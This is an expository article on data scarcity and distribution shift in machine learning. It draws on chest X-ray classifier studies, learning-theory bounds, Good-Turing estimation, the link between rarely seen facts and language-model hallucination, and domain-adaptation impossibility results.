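# Data starvation in machine learning: too little relevant data, and use outside the design domain

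## What it means for a model to lack data or leave its design domain

Data starvation means that a machine learning model has few or no relevant examples of the task it must perform. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. Most researchers refer to small samples, the long tail (the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a large share), distribution shift or out-of-distribution generalisation. Engineers also use "data starvation" for processors that idle while they wait for data, which *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) calls a data stall. A related problem arises when people use a model outside its design domain, the conditions under which its developers built it and tested that it worked. The two problems overlap, but a model can lack examples of a task inside its design domain, and it can perform tolerably on cases its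 developers never considered.

### Fitting a model and testing it

A supervised model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turns an input into a prediction. In a classifier for chest X-rays, the input x is an image and the label y records whether the patient has pneumonia. Developers collect n labelled images, run them through the model f and compute a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label. An optimisation program then changes the parameters in many small steps to lower the average loss over the examples:

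(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Any pattern in the images that lowers this average will serve, whether or not it has anything to do with lungs.

A large model can reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so developers hold back some labelled images to test it on. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) assigned 70% of patients to training, 10% to a tuning set for choosing settings, and 20% to a test set not used in training. They split by patient so that images of the same person would not appear in more than one set.

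What such a test can predict depends on two populations. The training distribution, P, is the population of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. The deployment distribution, Q, is the population of cases that arise in use. Held-out images from P estimate the expected loss under P, while a hospital needs to know the expected loss under Q. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the relation as

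R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f)

where R is expected loss and Δ is the price of changing distributions. If P and Q match, Δ is zero and the held-out test is a fair forecast, apart from sampling error. If they differ, a bigger test set from P only measures the wrong quantity more precisely. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add two practical troubles. Developers reuse the test set over successive rounds of work, so that information about it leaks into the model, and images in clinical use arrive without confirmed labels, so that a fall in performance is hard to notice.

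External validation gives some idea of Δ. It tests the finished model on data from a place or time that supplied none of its training data. Zech and colleagues did this with 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A model trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center reached 0.931 on held-out images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The margin around the Indiana figure is wide (0.745 to 0.885) because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. Internal performance beat external performance in three of their five comparisons, so a loss of this kind is common but not inevitable.

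Few developers now start from random parameters. Most take a model pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset for their task. Zech and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a network on radiographs after it had been pretrained on ImageNet, a database of everyday photographs. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when labels are scarce, pretraining can take its training signal from the images themselves. These are examples of transfer, the use of what a model learned on one task or population for another. Transfer usually helps, but when it leaves the model worse than training on the target task alone, researchers call it negative transfer.

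A pretrained model also no longer has a single training distribution. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an input can be ordinary for one stage of training and unfamiliar for another. A coding request in an odd format may resemble much of a language model's pretraining data but nothing in its later instruction training. If the model fails on that request, it fails because it doesn't follow the instruction, not because it lacks knowledge. Users can also supply examples in the prompt. Performance with a handful of examples is called few-shot, and performance with none is called zero-shot.

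### Four situations

A chest X-ray classifier trained on one hospital's adult patients may fail for four different reasons, and a fix for one may not help with another.

A hospital may have few examples of a rare disease. Hernia appears in 227 of the 112,120 NIH radiographs, or 0.2%. The training distribution does include hernia, so ten times as many radiographs would contain roughly ten times as many cases. With only 227, the model has few examples to learn from, and a test set holding a fifth of them would have about 45. Rarity also makes the labels worse. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a program to extract diagnoses from written reports, but too few reports mentioned a hernia for the program to work, so they searched for the word instead.

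The hospital may have no examples of children, in which case a sample ten times larger from the same wards would have none either. The data lacks coverage (statisticians say "support"), and a prediction for a child is extrapolation, prediction beyond the range of the training examples. A child's chest differs from an adult's in more than size. In young children, the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, casts a shadow that a classifier for adults can mistake for an enlarged heart.

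A second hospital may attach different diagnoses to the same images. Castro and colleagues observe that a model trained on hand-drawn tumour outlines learns to reproduce one particular way of annotating, which may not match the true anatomy. Similarly, if one hospital labels pneumonia from a radiologist's reading and another from a laboratory test, identical images can carry different labels. A classifier trained at the first hospital may then fail at the second even with plenty of examples, because the labelling rule it learned no longer holds, and more examples from the first hospital would reinforce that rule.

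Finally, the input may be poor or incomplete at the moment of use. Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, gave MedGemma, a medical model that handles images and text, two radiographs of the same object lodged in a gullet. The model identified the object in an upright frontal view, but missed it in a rotated view of the patient lying down and added findings that the image did not support. This single case does not show how often such errors occur. More rotated images in training might have helped, so poor input is partly a problem of what the training data covers. Missing information is harder to fix. A radiologist's report may be based on blood tests as well as the image, and if the image alone leaves the diagnosis open, more images will not settle it.

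### The design domain

Medical products carry a statement of whom they are for, and makers of automated vehicles formally specify the driving conditions their vehicles are meant for. Such a statement is the maker's declaration of intended use, which is separate from what the data actually cover.

A model can lack relevant data and be used outside its design domain, yet still perform well. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial chest X-ray tool, was trained on 262,445 radiographs of adults, and its European certificate covers patients aged 14 and over. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 958 children aged 2 to 14. The AUC for any relevant finding was 0.94 overall, 0.96 from age 7 and 0.91 below it, so the tool still ranked most images correctly. The recommended alarm threshold suited these children less well. The maker recommends flagging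 any score above 15 out of 100, but the best cut-off for these children was 44.5. Using the higher cut-off raised specificity (the share of healthy children correctly cleared) from 82.3% to 92.4% and lowered sensitivity (the share of sick children correctly flagged) from 87.5% to 80.0%. These results are better than daily practice would produce, because the researchers left out children under two and discarded 42 of the original 1,000 images for poor quality.

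Results across imaging tools are less favourable. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that used unmodified adult models on children. Eighteen reported worse performance, with the largest deficits at age two and under. Some of the studies share patients, so they amount to fewer than 20 independent tests.

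### Types of distribution shift

A shortage of hernia images involves no difference between P and Q at all. The other situations usually do, and any such difference is a distribution shift. An input or task is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would produce it rarely or never. With X for the input and Y for the label, the standard types are these:

- Covariate shift: P(X) ≠ Q(X), while P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). The mix of images changes, but a given image still implies the same probability of disease. A new scanner or an older clientele may have this effect.
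- Label shift: P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), while P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y). The disease becomes more or less common, but looks the same in those who have it.
- Concept shift: P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X). The same image now implies a different probability of disease, as when the second hospital labels by a different standard.

Label shift also changes P(Y | X), the correct reading of an image, even though the disease looks the same. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs and 1.2% of the NIH ones. If an image feature is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, then by Bayes' rule a patient with that feature has an 84% chance of pneumonia at the Mount Sinai rate and an 11% chance at the NIH rate. Label shift mainly harms calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On a plot of observed against predicted frequency, where a slope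 of 1 is ideal, Zech and colleagues found a slope of 0.047 for a model moved from Mount Sinai to NIH and 10.4 for one moved the other way.

Real changes seldom fit these categories. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes covariate and label shift as the most popular assumptions and reports the criticism that neither is enough alone for common tasks. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) describes a more basic problem with concept shift, which is ill-defined where the training and deployment cases do not overlap. If the training distribution contains no children, it does not define a probability of pneumonia given a child's image, so there is no original relation between image and diagnosis to compare with the one in deployment.

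A second classification handles that case better. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, consider features z of the input that do not themselves determine the label, such as the colour of an aeroplane. Diversity shift comes from values of z that occur on only one side, in other words from unseen kinds of case. Correlation shift comes from values that occur on both sides but go with different labels: a misleading cue stops holding. With p for training and q for deployment, and with sums in place of their integrals, the measures are

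diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values found on one side only

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, over values found on both sides, with the inner sum over labels y

Diversity shift and correlation shift both run from 0 to 1. If the training patients are all adults and a fifth of the new hospital's patients are children, the diversity shift in age group is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. For correlation shift, suppose half the images at each hospital carry the mark of a portable scanner. In training, 90% of marked and 10% of unmarked images show pneumonia; at the new hospital, half of each do. The correlation shift is 0.4. A model that relied only on the mark would be right 90% of the time at the training hospital and 50% at the new one. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, say that diversity shift generalises covariate shift, while correlation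 shift can stem from a hidden variable that affects both the cue and the label. Here the hidden variable might be the ward, since staff fetch a portable scanner for very sick patients.

No test at the first hospital would expose the problem. Zhao's toy model shows why. If the cue agrees with the label equally often in all the training data, those data cannot reveal that it is unstable, and training may favour it because it is easier to learn than the disease. Zech and colleagues found strong signs of this in practice. A network identified the hospital system from the image alone for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs, and ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. They then built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was split between the two systems. Performance held up in Indiana when the two rates were equal,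 but a tenfold difference raised performance on the pooled test images and not in Indiana.

COVID-19 classifiers had the same weakness. Those in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half their predictive performance at new hospital systems. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* describes earlier models that had learned to tell whether the patient was a child.

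### Large datasets and undisclosed ones

The number of relevant examples is the size of the dataset multiplied by the share that is relevant, which can be very small. Muringathuparambil and colleagues list the main public chest X-ray collections. Children make up under 1% of about 112,000 NIH images, under 1% of 377,000 in MIMIC-CXR, under 2% of 224,000 in CheXpert and about 3% of 160,000 in PadChest. A collection from Guangzhou has only 5,856 images, but all are of children, so on these figures it has more relevant examples for a model of childhood pneumonia than any of the other four. It may still be poor training data for a model used on children in Johannesburg, where tuberculosis is common.

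The contents of a chest X-ray collection can at least be counted, but for a model trained on much of the web, the evidence needed to show that a test is out-of-distribution is often unavailable. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined CLIP, a model that links images with text and had done remarkably well on sketches and paintings, supposedly an unfamiliar domain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted a public web collection of about 200 million images and found at least 16 million such renditions in it. Earlier researchers had removed near-duplicates of the test images, but other sketches in the same style remained. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on natural images only, its performance on renditions fell markedly, which showed that much of the apparent generalisation had come from training on similar images.

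They could establish this because the collection was public. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 language model releases with publicly downloadable parameters. Three met the criterion for disclosing the domains of the pretraining text, and none met the criterion for reporting overlap between training and test data. The criteria are strict, and some developers had reported overlap for selected benchmarks without meeting the second one. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training data among the subjects on which the companies with the best-known models are most opaque.

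Researchers get around this by studying models whose training data is known. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that combine vision and language, checked its items only against models with disclosed training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then introduced typos that were almost guaranteed to be new to the model. Both methods give more certainty about what is new to a model, but the models they use are less like the systems most people use. For a closed commercial model, calling an input "out-of-distribution" usually means guessing what data its makers collected.

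### Kinds of evidence

Theorems give the firmest conclusions about these failures, including bounds on error, but only for data that satisfy their assumptions. Experiments that delete part of the training data and keep everything else fixed can show that the missing examples caused a failure. These experiments take a lot of compute, so researchers mostly run them on smaller models. Transfer tests and benchmarks compare many models on tasks or data that differ from those of training, but the results depend heavily on which test is chosen. Studies of training corpora relate performance to how often a subject occurs in the text or images, but frequent subjects may also be easier.

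Evidence from systems in use is closer to what a hospital or a driver needs to know. Field evaluations of weather and medical models measure performance under real conditions, where several things change at once, so causes are hard to separate. Accident investigations reconstruct single events in detail but cannot show how often such events happen. Trials of warnings and remedies test whether a system can recognise unfamiliar input, and whether more data, different training or a human check reduces the harm.

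## What theory proves about small samples and rare cases

If the training and deployment distributions are the same and the only difficulty is a shortage of examples, theorems can bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new cases. They also give ways to estimate how much of the population a sample has missed.

### How error falls with sample size

A developer chooses among M candidate classifiers by trying them on n labelled images. Let R̂(f) be the share of those images that classifier f gets wrong, and R(f) its error rate over the whole training distribution. If the images are independent draws from that distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate satisfies

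|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ √( [ln(2M) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n )

Zhao's proof starts with one classifier fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that R̂ differs from R by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). Zhao then adds up this limit over all M candidates, which covers whichever one the developer picks, and solves for ε to get the bound.

With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 9.4 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.94 points for 100,000, so a hundred times the data makes the margin ten times smaller. The number of candidates matters much less because only its logarithm enters the formula. For a single classifier fixed before anyone looked at the images, the margin with 1,000 images is still 4.3 points. This is the margin that applies when a classifier is tested on held-out images, and a small test set establishes little. A fifth of the NIH collection contains about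 45 hernia images, and a classifier's sensitivity measured on them could be off by 20 points.

The margin shrinks faster if one candidate is perfect and the developer picks a candidate that makes no training errors. That candidate's true error is at most [ln M + ln(1/δ)]/n, which is 1.7% for 1,000 images and 0.017% for 100,000.

These formulas give guarantees, but measured errors follow a different curve. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on training sets of increasing size. They described a learning curve with three regions. With very little data, a model does about as well as guessing. Error then falls roughly as a·n^(−b) + c, a power law in the sample size n. Eventually it levels off at c, the irreducible error caused by wrong labels and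 by inputs that don't determine the answer.

The regions are an empirical finding, and Hestness and colleagues did not reach the floor in realistic tasks. They measured exponents b between 0.07 and 0.35, where most theory gives 0.5 or 1. Ten times the data removes 55% of the reducible error when b is 0.35, but only 15% when b is 0.07. A pilot study can also mislead if it has too little data to get past the first region, where extra data seems to make no difference.

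### Rare conditions and clean test records

Average accuracy can hide a model's errors on rare cases. A condition with prevalence p is absent from n random cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). For a condition that affects 1 person in 2,000, the probability is 61% for 1,000 cases and 5% for 6,000. On average, 6,000 cases contain three such patients. To be 95% sure of having at least ten, a hospital would need about 31,000 cases. If there are a hundred conditions this rare, a dataset of 6,000 will lack about five of them. Together, the hundred conditions affect around 5% of patients, so a classifier that misdiagnosed all of those patients could still be 95% accurate.

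The same arithmetic limits what a test without failures can prove. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* A classifier that catches all 45 hernias in its test set may still miss 1 in 15. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once per million uses takes about three million trials without a failure.

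The trials must also be independent and resemble later use. A thousand images of 50 patients are weaker evidence than images of a thousand patients.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

These calculations require the prevalence of a condition, which nobody knows for conditions that have never been observed. Alan Turing devised an estimate that doesn't require it, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate approximates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next case will be of a kind not yet seen. It equals the share of the sample that consists of kinds seen exactly once.

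Suppose a clinic records 20 diagnoses: nine of pneumonia, five of heart failure, three of rib fracture, and one each of hernia, tuberculosis and sarcoidosis. Three of the 20 records have a diagnosis that appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next diagnosis will be new to the clinic is 15%. This is reasonable because if we remove one of the 20 records at random, there is a 15% chance that it is one of those three and its diagnosis does not appear among the other 19.

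The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/δ)/n), which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, the margin is 5.1 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 0.5 for a million. For the clinic's 20 records it exceeds 100 points, so the formula puts no useful limit on the error in the 15% estimate. The estimate gives only the total probability of the unseen kinds and does not identify them.

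### Facts seen once and the errors of language models

Kalai and Vempala applied this estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". A hallucination here is a plausible falsehood. The theorem concerns base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants.

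It applies to facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, so knowing a million birthdays does not help with the next one. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, though it may contain admissions of ignorance, that the text words each fact in only one way, and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these simplifying assumptions fail.

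Let s be the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number n of training examples. Let E be the number of wrong answers available for each question, which is 364 for birthdays. With probability at least 99%, the share of the model's responses that are wrong is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − miscalibration

The proof turns the language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The classifier is tested on an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the training data give no information about the true date, so the classifier can do no better than chance on that person. The classifier's error rate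 is therefore at least about half the missing mass, which means the model's error rate is at least about the whole missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate of that mass is s.

Kalai and colleagues suppose that 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, and conclude that a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms in their bound weaken this conclusion. Even with perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18% for 100 million training examples and 8% for a million, and there is no guarantee for 10,000.

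The errors need not involve the facts that appeared once. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can do about as well as the bound allows. The model in their proof memorises every fact in its training data and guesses only about the rest. The number of facts seen once matters because it indicates how many were never seen.

### What abstaining changes

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but the theorem allows this because the model would be badly calibrated. The miscalibration term compares the probability that the model gives to responses it rates above 1/E with the true probability of those responses. Pretraining drives this term towards zero, because if the two differed, rescaling the model's probabilities for those responses would lower the training loss.

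Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve the problem, because a calibrated base model reproduces how often people answer a question with "I don't know", and that rate does not depend on whether the model's own training data contained the answer.

Later training can make a model abstain when it is unsure, but the model then loses calibration in this sense. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is avoidable. For example, a system never hallucinates if it looks up a fixed set of answers, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". They think models still hallucinate partly because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so guessing always has a higher expected score. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 revision of their paper, they had Gemini 3 Pro answer each of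 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, but correct ones also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank the more cautious version lower.

### Replies to the once-seen result

Some hallucinations fall outside the theorem. Language models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references tend to appear in many places and so few should be facts seen only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys studies in which measured performance falls as facts become rarer, but the rarer facts include some that appeared several times.

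Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation on bigram models, which choose each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts and varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is half the increase expected from the slogan "one error per once-seen fact", but it is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without loss of accuracy, which supports the theorem's claim that the link between errors and rare facts depends partly on calibration.

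Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the 2023 framework to prove that a model producing statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated, and that a larger corpus alone does not prevent this. The proof assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

That assumption is the main weakness of the framework as an account of knowledge in general. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that the assumption leaves a model almost no chance of discovering anything. In science, known results make some untested claims more plausible than others. If each of these plausible claims has a probability between α and β of being true, a model that proposes them will make, on average, between α/(1 − α) and β/(1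 − β) true claims (discoveries) for every false one (a hallucination). At a probability of one half, this ratio is one to one.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained language models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then scored the proposals against results published after the training data ended. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once consistently led to more correct discoveries. The theorem is convincing for birthdays, but in a field with learnable structure some of a model's new statements will be true, so a high share of facts seen only once is not always a defect in a dataset.

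### Why memorising single examples can help

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2020) argued that memorisation, which developers usually treat as a fault, can be necessary for the best accuracy. He modelled a population as a mixture of many groups, such as chest X-rays with unusual combinations of disease and anatomy. In his model, the group frequencies have a long tail, and knowing one group's label does not help predict another's.

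In a sample of n examples, many groups will then appear only once. Such an example may be an outlier that will never recur, or it may represent a group that makes up about 1/n of all future cases, and the learning algorithm cannot distinguish the two. When the tail is long, the second possibility is common enough that fitting these examples exactly reduces error on future cases, on average.

Under Feldman's bound, a model's expected error exceeds the best achievable by at least τ times the number of once-seen training examples it gets wrong. Here τ is the expected frequency of a group, given that it appeared once in the training data. If 10,000 of 100,000 training images are the only ones of their kind and τ is 1 in 200,000, a model that gets all 10,000 wrong has an expected accuracy at least 5 percentage points below the best achievable.

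The argument is weak if the lone examples are mostly errors or outliers, or if the labels of rare groups can be inferred from common groups. Where the argument does apply, methods that limit memorisation to protect privacy will reduce accuracy most on rare groups.

### Why data need prior assumptions

Birthdays and Feldman's isolated groups are cases where the rest of the data does not help. Whether other cases can help depends on an assumption about how cases are related, which the data alone cannot supply. Suppose a patient is described by four yes-or-no symptoms, which gives 16 possible patients, and the training data contain the correct diagnosis, ill or well, for 12 of them. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to diagnose the other four, all consistent with the data. Averaged over those 16 ways, every learning method gets two of the four patients right, the same as tossing a coin. Wolpert (1996)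 proved the general version, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*.

A method can do better than a coin flip only if some of the 16 possibilities are likelier than others and the method favours those. It might assume that patients who differ in only one symptom usually have the same diagnosis. Many image networks assume that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. Pretraining, like other ways to get more from a small dataset, brings in assumptions from outside that dataset. A wrong assumption can make predictions worse than chance.

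In learning theory, the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how much a class of classifiers rules out in advance. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three suitably placed points on a page in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all 16, so their VC dimension is three. Zhao presents a classic theorem that some method can learn every rule in a class, whatever the distribution of inputs, exactly when the class's VC dimension is finite. The theorem assumes that the true rule belongs to the class. The number of parameters is a poor guide to the VC dimension, which is infinite for a sine wave whose only adjustable parameter is its frequency.

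### What worst-case bounds cannot say about a particular network

For classes with infinitely many classifiers, the error bounds use the VC dimension instead of M. A network of simple on-off units with p parameters has a VC dimension at most of order p log p. The resulting bound is informative only when the number of examples is at least comparable to the number of parameters, but many networks with far more parameters than examples still do well on new cases.

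A more precise measure of what an architecture can represent would not fix this. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on real images with randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted those labels almost perfectly, even though nothing learned from random labels could carry over to new images. The same kinds of network generalise well when trained on the true labels. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must hold in both cases, so it cannot guarantee a small error in either.

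Some bounds take account of the trained network. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network whose parameters vary randomly around their trained values. They include a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of those parameters is from one fixed before training. One version in Zhao's book limits the average error to 2R̂ + 2[KL + ln(1/δ)]/n with probability at least 1 − δ, where R̂ is the average training error and n is the number of training examples. With 60,000 images, a training error of 2%, a KL divergence of 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees an average error below 21%. That limit may be far above the error that a held-out test would find. Researchers have nevertheless obtained informative bounds of this type for networks that read handwritten digits.

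Even a tight bound of this kind limits only the average error over the training distribution. A network with a guaranteed error rate below 1% could still be wrong about every patient with a condition that affects 1 in 2,000, and the guarantee no longer holds if the network is used on data from a different distribution.

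## What theory proves about use on a different distribution

When a model is used on a different distribution, its error on held-out images from the old one no longer predicts its error on the new one. Theorems can still bound the extra error, but only under some assumption about how the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q are related. Researchers call P the source and Q the target. Domain adaptation means learning from the source for use on the target. Usually, the developer has labelled data from the source, such as images from one hospital, but only unlabelled data from the target, such as images from another hospital.

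### A limit on deployment error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier f in a chosen class satisfies

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

Here R_P(f) is the classifier's error on the training distribution. The middle term, ½d, is a divergence between the two sets of inputs. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of the images at each hospital, and ½d is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair. The last term, λ, is the total error over both hospitals of the best joint classifier, the one in the class with the smallest such total.

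Suppose a classifier is wrong about 5% of adults at the first hospital and is then used at the second, which treats children. For any two classifiers, the rate at which they disagree differs between adults and children by at most 12 percentage points. The classifier with the lowest combined error on the two groups is wrong about 3% of adults and 4% of children, so λ is 7%. The original classifier's error on children is then at most 5 + 12 + 7 = 24%.

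The proof is short. If f is wrong about a child, then either the best joint classifier is also wrong or the two disagree, so f's error on children is at most 4% plus their disagreement rate on children. That rate is at most 12 points above their disagreement rate on adults, which is at most 5% + 3% = 8% because they can disagree about an adult only when one of them is wrong. f's error on children is therefore again at most 4% + 12% + 8% = 24%.

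A developer can estimate the divergence without any diagnoses, by training another classifier to tell the two hospitals' images apart. The more accurate that classifier is, the larger the divergence. This works well only for simple classes. With a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 unlabelled images from each hospital, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is already 20 points, and the VC dimension of a modern network is far larger. Flexible classes also make the divergence large. Zech and colleagues trained a network that recognised the hospital system in over 99.9% of images. In a class that contains such a network, ½d is close to its maximum of 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. The formula is therefore better for understanding what can go wrong than for predicting a particular network's error rate.

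λ is a different kind of problem, because it includes an error rate on the second hospital's diagnoses. Suppose that hospital recorded the opposite diagnosis for every child. The images would be the same and so would the divergence. But every classifier's error on children would change from e to 1 − e, and by the bound λ would rise from 7% to at least 81%. The developer's data are identical in the two cases, so no calculation on them can tell which value is right.

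*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the separate term for training error from the bound but keeps λ. The method looks for a classifier h that satisfies a condition for every f in the class: on deployment images, h disagrees with f no more often than f is wrong in training. When f is the best joint classifier, the condition limits h's deployment error to λ plus a small allowance. If the training and deployment inputs differ, the allowance grows by at most a version of the divergence. Removing the training-error term would lower the limit in the example from 24% to 19% if the other terms stayed the same. Stavropoulos also studies learners that may return no classifier when they cannot certify the transfer. The guarantees for these learners still contain λ, so a classifier they do return can be badly wrong if the labelling rule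 has changed.

### Reweighting the training cases

Importance weighting is a common attempt to correct for a shift. Each training case x gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where q and p are the frequencies of such a case in deployment and in training. If children are 2% of the training distribution and 20% of the deployment distribution, each child counts ten times. Under covariate shift, where a given image implies the same probability of disease in both places, the expected value of the weighted training loss equals the deployment loss.

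The weighted average is less stable than an ordinary one. An average of n independent losses, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. With weights the variance is σ²Σw²/(Σw)², so the weighted sample carries as much information as an unweighted sample of size

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose one kind of case makes up 1% of the training distribution but 90% of deployment cases. A training case of that kind gets the weight 0.9/0.01 = 90, and any other case gets 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. Among 1,000 labelled training cases, about ten are of that kind. The weights add up to about 1,000 and their squares to about 81,000, so n_eff is 1,000,000/81,000, or about 12. The developer's 1,000 labelled cases are therefore about as useful as 12 from the new hospital, and it would take about 81,000 of them to match 1,000 from the new hospital.

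If the important kind made up 0.1% of the training distribution, the 1,000 cases would be worth about one, and the sample would have a 37% chance of containing no such case. With no coverage, p(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. Software may not report an error, because it computes weights only for the cases it has. The result would then describe only the other 10% of patients.

Weighting can also fail where coverage is good. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed this with a pair of constructed tasks in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In a version with round numbers, patients have a test result between 0 and 100, spread evenly in the training data. Those below 70 are ill, those from 70 to 90 are well, and those above 90 are ill. The classifier must use a single cut-off and call everyone below it ill. The best cut-off for the training data is 70, which misclassifies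 10% of patients.

At the second hospital every patient scores above 90. The unweighted classifier predicts that they are all well and is always wrong. Weighting makes the training cases above 90 count most, which moves the cut-off to 100, and the classifier is always right. Now suppose instead that patients above 90 at the second hospital are well. The unweighted classifier is then always right and the weighted one always wrong. This second task breaks the covariate shift assumption, but the labelled training data and the unlabelled deployment data are the same in both tasks, so a developer cannot tell from them whether to use the weights.

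### Impossibility and hardness

Ben-David and colleagues considered three assumptions: a small divergence, a small λ, and covariate shift. The 2010 bound shows that the first two together are enough for a method to succeed. Their impossibility theorems show that covariate shift with only one of the other two is not enough. For any learning method and any number of labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment cases, some labelling rule satisfies both assumptions but gives the method an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

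An example with patients' ages illustrates the construction for a small divergence. Suppose the first hospital saw only patients whose age in days is odd, and all of them were well. The second hospital sees only patients whose age in days is even. Classifiers that use an age threshold can barely separate the two groups, so the divergence is tiny. The training data fit both the rule that everyone is well and the rule that people are ill whenever their age in days is even. Covariate shift holds under both rules, because each assigns the same diagnosis to a given age at either hospital. The rules disagree about every patient at the second hospital, so any method's error rates there under the two rules add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

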